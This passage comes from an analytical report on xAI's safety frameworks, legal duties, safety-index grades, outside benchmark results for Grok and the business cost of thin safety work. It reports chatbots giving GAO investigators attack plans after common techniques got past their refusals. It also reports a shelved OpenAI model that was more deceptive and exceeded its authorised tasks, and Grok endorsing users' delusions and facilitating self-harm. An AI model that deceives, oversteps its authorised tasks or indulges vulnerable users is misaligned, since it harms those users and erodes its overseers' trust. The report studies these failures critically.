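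SB 53 doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as taking "a light-touch approach" that relies on openness and sets no particular standards for a company's plan. The bill's main innovation is that a company can be liable for ignoring its own plan. When Newsom signed the bill, Drew pointed to Grok Code Fast 1 in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI had released that model a month earlier in breach of its own limit on dishonesty. A similar breach in 2026 could lead to a penalty.

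xAI wrote its new framework to comply with SB 53 and published it in the last days of December 2025. It adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also named some of its security measures, such as encrypting its models and monitoring for unauthorised transfers, where the August version had only asserted that security was adequate. The two numerical limits stayed the same. xAI still did not name the "risk owners" who were supposed to carry out regular audits, and much of what it would do in an emergency remained something it "may" do.

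The document presented Grok's availability on X as a safety advantage, because xAI staff could watch how the public used it and respond rapidly to risks. xAI last updated the document on 30 December, just as the image scandal was beginning, but it was slow to respond to the scandal. The law would not have helped much, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover sexual images of real people, however many there are.

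xAI replaced this framework with another that took effect on 30 June 2026, eight days before it released Grok 4.5. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons. To judge by the Grok 4.6 card, the revised framework sets thresholds for dangerous knowledge, which the versions of August and December 2025 did not. xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below them but did not print the numbers beside the results. If the virology test has its own threshold, it must be above Grok 4.6's score of 67.4%, which is about three times the experts' average.

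xAI concluded from these scores that Grok 4.6 would give only limited help to "an already-trained actor". That leaves out beginners, whom such a model might help most.

The late cards look like violations of SB 53. Grok 4.5 was the first model in a new family, so it is hard to argue that it needed no new report. xAI might reply that it had published the required information elsewhere, or that the test version of Grok 4.20 was not a full release. By early December 2026, no one had reported an enforcement action against xAI under this law. California's investigation of the sexualised images is separate.

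The protection for whistleblowers came too late for Devin Kim, whose lawyers have to rely on older laws.

### The European rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

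Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter, calling the copyright part an overreach. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. Most of that material stays with the office, so outsiders can't tell how thorough xAI's reports are.

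xAI's later statements make its position less clear. It published its first summary of training data in July 2026, for Grok 4.5, and stated there that it had not signed the code, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The likeliest explanation is that the form concerns training data and copyright, and xAI never accepted the code's rules on copyright. It is also possible that the company has withdrawn from the safety chapter, which would leave it with the same legal duties but no agreed way of meeting them.

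The summary has little to do with safety. xAI ticked all six categories of data source, including user data and synthetic data, and chose the largest size band, more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). That band is wide enough to include the training data of an open model with 3 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Grok.

As in California, nobody had reported a penalty against xAI under these rules by early December. The Commission's investigation of Grok's images is a separate case.

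### Early access for the US government

In May 2026 xAI agreed to let the US government examine its models before their public release. Government officials know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no company does, so the agreement could give xAI's very small safety team expertise that the company would struggle to hire.

The benefit to the public is less clear. xAI released three models after the agreement, and neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the Grok 4.6 card mentions a government test. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name, none of them a government body. Officials may well have tested both models and kept the results secret, which would be normal for national security work. In that case, the agreement may make Grok safer without giving people outside the government any evidence that it does.

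The US government acted on such concerns in June. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) describes how the government forced Anthropic's Fable offline on national security grounds, days after the model's release. Fable returned on 1 July. A company that expects similar treatment has a commercial reason to give officials early access to its models, whatever it thinks of safety testing.

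### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating of AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose call for a pause Musk signed in 2023. For each edition, the institute's staff collect evidence on a set of indicators, and independent experts use that evidence to grade the companies.

| Edition | Companies | xAI's rank | xAI's grade | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
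| December 2024 | 6 | 5th | D− | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | 4th | D | C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 4th | D | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7th | F | C+ |

xAI had no safety framework at the time of the first edition and had a draft by the second. In December 2025 the reviewers had a finished framework and four model cards to assess, but the grade stayed at D.

For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, xAI had lost most of its known safety staff and Grok had flooded X with sexualised images, either of which could have lowered xAI's grade.

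xAI also did not answer the institute's survey. The grades rest largely on public documents, and the survey is a company's chance to describe work it hasn't published. Five companies completed it and none of them failed. Four did not, and three of those failed. Companies that take safety seriously may simply be more willing to answer, but a company that stays silent also gets no credit for anything it does in private. An F can therefore mean that xAI does very little or that it shows very little, and the index can't fully separate the two.

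Another reason for caution is that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might give much less importance to existential safety, the industry's weakest category. Mistral also objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. This objection hardly applies to xAI, which keeps the weights of its current models private.

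The drop in xAI's grade from D to F is evidence that the reviewers' opinion of the company had worsened. Its fall in rank is weaker evidence, because the institute added a ninth company in July, which exaggerates the fall a little. Hostility to Musk is not a convincing explanation for the grade, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and it ranked xAI above Meta in three editions in a row.

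In the same edition, the reviewers also criticized the leading companies. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified levels of danger, which they called "moving the goalposts". xAI had accepted such a commitment in Seoul but never wrote a firm version into the frameworks it published in 2025, so it had less of a commitment to weaken.

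### What the leaders did in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI went further than xAI in letting outsiders see their work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

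An evaluator inside the company can find out how staff chose the tests, what they left out of the model card, and whether managers overruled them, which are the main things outsiders don't know about xAI. In spring 2026, an inside evaluator could have asked why the agent results didn't include the comparison with Grok 4, or whether anyone at xAI had the power to stop a release.

In a post on its biology safeguards, xAI promised broader testing before release, more evaluations by third parties and better monitoring after it. It did not name the third parties or offer them the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. Embedding evaluators at xAI would require both a contract and staff for them to talk to, and it is unclear how many people at xAI now work on safety.

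In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The episode shows that a safety test can hold back a release when managers are prepared to act on it. It also suggests that the delay can be modest, in this case roughly a month or two for a company in a close race. xAI has never announced that it held back a Grok model because of a safety result, and in 2025 it released two models that exceeded the company's own limit. Grok 4.8 has taken longer than planned, but EconoTimes reported that Musk attributed the delay partly to engineers rewriting the software used to train and run it.

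## How Grok models compare with rivals in outside safety tests

If xAI's small safety team made Grok less safe, Grok ought to do worse than its competitors when outsiders put the same questions to all of them. Researchers ran several such comparisons between August 2025 and November 2026. Grok usually did worse than models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and often about as badly as Google's Gemini. The main studies did not test Grok as an agent, so they can't be used to check xAI's own figures on how it behaves as one.

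### Help with planning attacks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most widely used chatbots in spring 2026: Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each chatbot gave GAO's investigators a usable attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026). Two of the plans were for a bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid. GAO then consulted experts and did its own research to check that the plans were realistic.

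All four products resisted to some extent, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around this with well-known techniques. The near-perfect refusal rates in xAI's own model cards came from fixed lists of requests, which are an easier test than a person who keeps trying for several hours.

GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and it gave each chatbot only one randomly assigned scenario, so the results don't show whether Grok complied sooner than the others. They do show that companies with much larger safety teams had not stopped this kind of misuse either. Anthropic's written comments to GAO take up six pages, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. A short letter is weak evidence, though xAI also did not answer the AI Safety Index survey.

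In a classified review of language models in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in Claude and other rivals, according to a press report. The report appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Outsiders can't check the review, and it took place before xAI released Grok 3.

### Antisemitism and extremism

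In August 2025, a month after Grok praised Hitler on X, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, began testing whether Grok also handled ordinary questions about Jews worse than other chatbots did. By October its researchers had held more than 25,000 chats with Grok and five other models, according to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). xAI's main model at the time was Grok 4. Gizmodo lists the others as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4.

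The researchers asked six models survey questions and open questions, held longer conversations with them, and had them summarise documents and interpret images. They graded each model on whether it recognised a harmful or false theory and argued against it. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored lowest. All six had gaps, especially with extremist material.

The test did not try to trick the models, so its results give some indication of what an ordinary user would see. But the scoring rewards a model for volunteering a rebuttal. A model loses points if it accurately summarises an antisemitic document without comment, though its developer might reply that the user had asked only for a summary. One of the three subject areas was hostility to Zionism, where people disagree about which claims are prejudice and which are politics. The same rules applied to all six models,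 so they don't explain away Grok's last place, but they put a chatbot at a disadvantage if its developer wants it to lecture people less. ADL also warned that its results describe one moment, and xAI has replaced Grok 4 several times since.

### Users with delusions

Over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that it is conscious or that they have made a discovery of cosmic importance. A few of these cases ended in hospitalization or death. Grok has done particularly badly in studies of how chatbots respond to such users.

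Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models using a conversation between GPT-5 and "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher played Lee, drawing on published cases and advice from psychiatrists. Each model answered 16 test messages under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. Human raters graded the replies on ten kinds of behaviour.

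Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper and quicker version of Grok 4.1, was in a high-risk group with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. The researchers included GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, as a known example of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did much better. The gap widened in longer conversations, because the high-risk models tended to get worse while the other two intervened more firmly. PC Gamer reported that in one reply Grok told the user to drive an iron nail through a mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards.

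Lee was a single invented patient. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They replayed each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the model under test write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour, and the table gives the share that did. Lower is safer in the first five rows and higher is safer in the last two.

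| Behaviour | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 62.3% | 32.1% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 66.2% | 50.2% | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 71.9% | 59.2% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Facilitates self-harm | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Facilitates violence | 14.9% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Discourages self-harm | 37.4% | 37.4% | 47.4% | 70.0% |
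| Discourages violence | 20.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 51.0% |

Moore and colleagues tested 18 models and settings, and Grok 4.20 had the worst rate in each of the first five rows, though one of Google's smaller models came within half a point of it on endorsing delusions. Grok did better at steering people away from harm. It matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-harm, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models beat it on violence.

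These percentages overstate how often a typical user would see such replies, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong. The samples for the most serious behaviours are also small. Grok's 7% on self-harm represents about 14 of roughly 200 replies, taken from conversations with five people. The judge's verdicts matched human labels about 78% of the time.

An OpenAI model did the judging, OpenAI and Google helped pay for the work, and OpenAI's models came out best, which might also make readers suspect bias. But Google's models did poorly despite the company's funding, and Nicholls's human raters had also put a recent OpenAI model in the safer group. Two teams using different methods ranked the models in a similar order, so Grok's weakness with deluded users is one of the better-supported findings about its behaviour.

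### Children and teenagers

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, June 2026) tests how chatbots respond to children and to adults who want to use a chatbot against children. Its 500 prompts fall into 12 categories, such as emotional dependence, grooming and extortion. In a good reply, the chatbot recognises the danger and refuses, calms the situation or directs the child to human help. The researchers used three AI models to grade the replies, after calibrating the models against the judgements of parents and a clinical psychologist.

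Failure rates for the seven models tested ranged from 2% to 58%. Grok 4.1 Fast was in the middle of the range, failing on 33.1% of the prompts, almost the same as Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 33.6%. But Grok's failures were the most severe on average, and it produced 11 of the 13 replies that the graders rated worst.

The benchmark does not penalise excessive caution, so a model that refused everything would look very safe. GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and one of the three graders, which could have biased the grading, although the researchers reduced this risk by using graders from three different companies.

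The most recent comparison is more favorable to xAI. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17 in conversations about mental health. Twelve clinicians helped to write 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. For example, a teenager might accept a suggestion to talk to a parent in one version and refuse it in another. An OpenAI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and an AI judge graded the chatbots on 22 criteria. The table shows the share of failures when the chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers.

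| Area | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute harm, such as suicide risk or abuse | 50.0% | 44.4% | 52.6% | 26.5% | 15.4% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits | 47.1% | 39.2% | 70.8% | 44.3% | 8.8% |
| Emotional dependence and posing as human | 64.5% | 47.9% | 65.7% | 25.3% | 19.1% |

Grok 4.7 failed less often than Gemini 4 Argon in all three areas, and less often than Claude Opus 5.5 on medical limits. It also improved on Grok 4.5 in every row, although xAI released the two models less than 11 weeks apart. Each figure is based on 68 to 249 cases, so chance could explain the smaller improvements, but it is less likely to explain the fall of almost 17 points in the last row.

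Preliminary scores for 17 models also show Grok improving. *Research Output* (2026), from the research group EuroSafeAI, gives Grok 4.20 an overall score of 71 and Grok 4.1 Fast 66, though the difference may be partly because Grok 4.1 Fast was a budget model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73, GPT-5.5 scored 76, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 81. EuroSafeAI expects to revise these results, but they still help balance the delusion studies by placing Grok 4.20 only slightly behind most of its competitors.

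### The model and the product

Moore, Nicholls, Mock and their colleagues all tested Grok through its API, which programmers use to connect a model to their own software. xAI can add instructions, filters, memory and other features in the app, on the website and on X, so the same model can be safer or more dangerous depending on how people reach it. The MechaHitler posts, for instance, seem to have appeared only on X.

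Results for OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest how much a model's behaviour might differ between an API and a consumer product. Most of the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues collected came from people using that model in ChatGPT, and 86% of the original replies showed the delusional behaviours the researchers were looking for. When they gave GPT-4o the same conversations through the API, the figure was 50%. Much of the drop probably comes from having selected the worst conversations. The researchers also suggested that ChatGPT's own instructions and its memory of earlier chats might have contributed. If so, tests through an API can make a consumer product look safer than it is.

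The best evidence about Grok as a product comes from Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), which rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Testers used the app, the website and the X account, with free and paid subscriptions, from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers wouldn't know about.

Several of the failures were in features xAI built around the model. The website did not check ages, and the app accepted any date of birth the user entered. Teenagers who gave their real age got a restricted version with a companion called Good Rudi, a red panda. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to use the adult companions' voices and produce sexual content. Grok also made sexualised images with Kids Mode on. The account on X followed looser rules than the app and was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories.

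Other failures match what researchers found through the API. Common Sense Media reported that when testers described symptoms of paranoia, Grok accepted the delusions, added conspiracy theories and did not suggest professional help. It also went along with teenagers who did not want to talk to an adult about their mental health. The layers xAI added evidently did not correct the model's weakness with vulnerable users.

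The assessment has no failure rates and did not run the same tests on rivals, so it can't show how much worse Grok was than ChatGPT or Gemini. It also describes Grok as it was in mid-January, at the height of the image scandal. The only praise was for Grok's ability to keep track of a long conversation.

### What the scores say about investment

Google's results are the main evidence against reading these tests as a measure of spending on safety. Google DeepMind received a C in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and xAI failed, yet Gemini 3 Pro was in the same high-risk group as Grok 4.1 Fast, and Gemini 4 Argon did worse with teenagers than Grok 4.7. If the number of safety staff determined these scores, Google should have been well ahead of xAI.

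The fit is poor partly because most of these tests measure something other than a safety team's main work. xAI's small team concentrated on severe harms such as cyberattacks. How a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager depends at least as much on the people who shape its personality and the managers who decide how engaging it should be. GAO's test came closest to the safety team's work, but it produced no ranking.

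A developer can also get a good score with little safety work. Mock and colleagues repeated every conversation with an added instruction that stated the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence. Across the 18 chatbots, overall failures fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. A developer could make that change in an afternoon without a safety team. Similarly, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of its replies in Moore's test, fewer than Claude Opus 4.7. It was no safer overall, since it discouraged self-harm in just 5.7% of replies, the worst result of any model tested.

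The added instruction helped little with the harder problems. Chatbots still missed 52% of indirect signs of suicide risk and failed in about three-quarters of cases involving self-harm. Results on acute harm are therefore probably a better indicator of sustained safety work than the overall averages. Grok 4.7 failed almost three times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol on acute harm, but less often than Google's model.

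xAI could also argue that Grok scores badly because the company wants fewer refusals, as some users do. This is a plausible explanation for part of the results. Grok's high rate of romantic replies, for instance, is hardly surprising from a company that sells a jealous girlfriend as a feature.

A policy of fewer refusals doesn't explain why Grok endorses delusions. A chatbot can discuss whether the world is a simulation and still tell the user that it isn't, and one that xAI describes as "maximally truth-seeking" should be good at this. xAI had no obvious reason to want Grok to endorse delusions. It seems more likely that the company didn't test for the problem or didn't get round to fixing it. Training Grok to be agreeable and to follow instructions closely may have made the problem worse.

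Nicholls and colleagues concluded that such failures are preventable, and their results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant support that. The problem grows over long conversations, so a test with single questions can miss it. Finding it would have taken some work, and a team of three might well not have had the time. But Google had the same problem without the same shortage of people, so xAI might have had it even with a larger team.

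## What low spending on safety gained and cost xAI

A company with a minimal-investment strategy on safety spends only what the law, its customers or a scandal forces it to. It may still test its models, publish reports and hire specialists, but it acts late and stops once the pressure eases. The strategy can make commercial sense because the company pays for the safety work, while people outside it suffer most of the harm the work would prevent.

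### Whether xAI chose this strategy

xAI does not appear to have published a safety budget, or any decision to keep one small. The evidence for a choice lies mostly in the timing. The company published its first draft framework on the day of the Seoul deadline, and a version written for California's SB 53 in the last days before that law took effect. It advertised for safety staff after the image scandal, and it promised to block revealing pictures of real people only where the law forbade them. Musk also defended having no safety team, which is an odd thing to do if he simply hadn't got round to hiring one.

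xAI could have afforded more than two or three safety staff in 2025, when research and development spending in SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI and X, more than quadrupled from $1,176 million to $5,064 million. These figures come from the second amended version of SpaceX's share prospectus (SpaceX, 2026), which the company filed on 3 June, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026).

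Another explanation is that xAI was a young company and hired safety staff late. Musk founded it in 2023, and it had only about 30 employees in April 2024. A start-up needs a working model before it needs people to test it. xAI also published the Grok 4 model card in August 2025 and the unflattering results of its sabotage audit in 2026, though no law required it to publish either.

Late hiring explains xAI's low spending on safety in 2024 fairly well. But if that were the whole explanation, the safety team should have grown with the company. Instead, it lost its leader in December 2025, when xAI was already releasing frontier models. From then on, minimal investment better describes what xAI did, whether or not anyone there thought of it as a strategy.

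### The price of a larger team

The table gives three rough estimates of the yearly cost if xAI had employed 50 people on safety in 2025, a number in the same range as the "dozens" at its rivals. The figures for pay, computing power and outside help are assumptions. The two percentages compare the totals with SpaceX's accounts for the AI segment.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, shares and overheads per person | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
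| The same for 50 people | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Computing power for tests and safety training | $20 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Outside evaluators and specialist data | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Total | $50 million | $110 million | $280 million |
| Share of 2025 operating loss ($6,355 million) | 0.8% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Share of 2025 research and development ($5,064 million) | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

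The segment lost about $17 million a day in 2025, so the middle estimate equals about six days of losses. That loss includes X, and much of it is depreciation on computers. SpaceX also reports a narrower measure that leaves out depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off charges. The segment lost $1,237 million on that measure, and the team would have added about 9% to that loss. This is more noticeable but still affordable for a company that spent $12,727 million on data centres and other capital investment that year. In March 2026 SpaceX paid a penalty of $518 million, nearly five times the middle estimate, to repay some of xAI's debt early.

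For xAI, skilled people were scarcer than money. Devin Kim, the dismissed safety engineer, counted 200 technical employees at the company, so a safety staff of 50 would have equalled a quarter of that number. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that the tight labour market had made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for AI.

Time was probably even scarcer. SpaceX told investors that "speed is a competitive advantage" and that it puts fast execution ahead of short-term profit margins. It was writing about rockets and data centres as well as Grok, but a company with that outlook has a reason to resist a team that can postpone a launch by a month. This explains why xAI might refuse to give safety staff a veto, but not why it had so few of them, because they can build filters, watch for abuse and write reports while others work on the next model.

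### Users, contracts and a high valuation

Grok became more popular during the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that it had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps and then rose into the top ten. Average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than on the same dates in December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country after another.

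These figures don't distinguish people who came for the permissive image tool from people who had seen Grok in the news, or show how many stayed or paid. Zeff and Dave (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that even in March, Grok had only 117 million monthly users, while OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Citing the Financial Times, Nolan wrote that people had used xAI's companions, another permissive feature, less than the company hoped, and that this frustrated Musk.

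The Department of Defense announced a $200 million contract with xAI on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's MechaHitler posts. Senator Warren questioned the contract in a letter that cited Grok's offensive and inaccurate answers and the advantage Musk might have gained from his government role. Three competitors received similar contracts, so the award was hardly a reward for spending little on safety. But it suggests that this very public failure did not hurt xAI's standing with the department.

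*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that the federal government also kept adopting Grok after the image scandal. The Department of Energy was trying it out at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, although the department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as still in progress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks, and other agencies could get it cheaply through a government-wide agreement.

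Federal guidance tells agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risks. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, saw little sign that any agency had reassessed Grok. Some reviews may have been secret. The Energy Department's inventory, however, is the government's own record.

SpaceX bought xAI while regulators in several countries were investigating Grok. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, up from $80 billion when xAI bought X less than a year earlier. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the price is poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

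SpaceX's public share sale in June is a better test. SpaceX warned at length about Grok's legal and reputational risks, and investors still valued the whole company at about $1.77 trillion. But they were also buying into its rocket business and its Starlink satellite internet service, so they may have accepted the risks despite disliking them.

### Lawsuits, markets and customers

The clearest cost so far is legal. Zeff and Dave reported that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. American accounting rules require such a reserve when a company considers a loss probable and can estimate it, so SpaceX thought it would probably have to pay. Grok's share of the reserve, which also covers other disputes, isn't public. If better safeguards had avoided a little over a fifth of the total, the savings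 would have paid for the 50-person team for a year, on the middle estimate of its cost.

In the prospectus, SpaceX singles out Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as sources of "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery, regulatory enforcement and an advertiser backlash. It mentions class actions and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how xAI and other companies tested chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX also warns that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores, and that dealing with AI risks might require "substantial investment in testing, moderation, guardrails" and other measures, which means it might later have to pay for work xAI had put off.

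Lawyers write such lists to cover almost anything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that listing an outcome doesn't mean the company expects it. But SpaceX wrote that inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had each blocked Grok for less than a month, so the lost sales were probably small.

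A ban that covered SpaceX's other businesses as well as Grok would cost the company far more. The Star noted that it was unclear whether regulators might bar only xAI from a market or all of SpaceX. Starlink needs permission from national regulators, and by March 2026 it served 164 countries, territories and other markets. Starlink's segment made an operating profit of $4.423 billion in 2025, while the AI and space segments both lost money.

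In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. Since the merger, SpaceX has owned X, Grok and Starlink, so a government that wanted to act against Grok would have a more direct reason to put pressure on Starlink. There is no public sign that any government has done so. Even a small chance of it would matter, because SpaceX could lose many times what a safety team costs.

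Businesses have been slower than the US government to adopt Grok. SpaceX acknowledges having "a limited number of customers for our AI products" compared with some competitors, and does not say why. Safety concerns may be part of the reason, since a bank or hospital has much to lose from a chatbot that praises Hitler. But Grok was also released a year after ChatGPT, and its performance or Musk's politics may have put off some customers.

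SpaceX's biggest AI customer is a competitor that outside reviewers rate much higher on safety. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 of its AI chips. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If neither does, SpaceX will receive $15 billion a year, compared with about $3.2 billion in revenue for its whole AI segment in 2025. Anthropic evidently needed more computing power, and xAI had some to spare. A reputation for safety may have helped Anthropic win the customers who created that demand, but we can't tell from the deal how much it helped.

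Staff losses are even harder to link to safety. Half of xAI's 12 founders, counting Musk, had left by February 2026. According to Nolan, one had gone to OpenAI, one had started a venture capital firm and one had left for health reasons. The departures worried some investors. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained that SpaceX's filing omitted a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group suggested SpaceX might need to check whether xAI's assets had lost value.

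### Whether xAI became faster

Grok 4 was close to the best models in the world in July 2025, two years after Musk presented the company. By November 2026 xAI was behind. International Business Times UK reported that month that Musk had called the coming Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and had predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus within two or three months. SpaceX had told investors in June that Grok 5 was in training.

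xAI's early speed probably had little to do with thin safety work. SpaceX says it brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, against an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The comparison somewhat favours xAI because it refitted existing buildings, but fast construction still gave the company a lot of computing power for training Grok. Skipping a few weeks of tests might have brought the release forward, but it wouldn't have raised the model's scores.

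We also can't conclude that low safety spending later slowed xAI down. In the months before Musk's remark, the company had lost all its founding researchers, gone through a merger and several reorganisations, and begun rewriting the software it uses to train Grok, any of which could delay a model. Its rivals also had more customers and kept improving. Nobody knows how xAI would have done through the same upheavals with a larger safety team.

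Low spending on safety may have slowed xAI somewhat. Engineers had to drop other work to deal with the MechaHitler posts and the image scandal, and some safety work also improves the product, such as training a coding agent not to claim it has finished a task it never started. Nobody has measured either effect. xAI's record is evidence against the idea that cutting safety work gives a company a lasting lead, since xAI spent little on safety and still fell behind.

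### Learning from OpenAI's models

xAI also saved effort by learning from a competitor. On 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted under questioning that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). In distillation, a developer collects the answers of another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model on them. Musk called it a general practice. He may be right, since tech workers had widely assumed that American companies did this to one another to avoid falling behind, as *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports.

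Grok could in principle have picked up OpenAI's safety behaviour in the same way, because a model trained on another's answers tends to imitate whatever they contain. If OpenAI's model had refused a question about nerve agents and xAI had kept that refusal in the training data, Grok would have become more likely to refuse similar questions. If xAI had asked only about mathematics and programming, or had removed the refusals, Grok would have become more capable without learning much restraint. Later training could also have weakened any caution Grok had learned.

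OpenAI's other protections would not have carried over. Its filters are separate from the model, its staff watch for abuse only on its own service, and its test results apply only to its own models. But distillation can spread bad behavior as easily as good behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, often encouraged delusions, and a model trained on its conversations might learn to do the same.

Distillation seems to have given xAI some of OpenAI's capabilities at low cost, but Grok's behaviour suggests that it inherited little of OpenAI's caution. An outside tester found no meaningful guardrails in Grok 4 at its release, and Grok 4.20 later endorsed users' delusions far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. xAI doesn't appear to have published which OpenAI models it used, or for what, so Grok could still have inherited some of that caution.

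Rivals have since restricted the use of their models by Musk's companies. Anthropic stopped xAI from using its models for coding, according to *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, SpaceX's newly acquired coding company, because Musk's companies had broken contracts. It reversed this decision on 2 December. SpaceX warns investors that competitors might distil Grok.

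### Pressure on competitors

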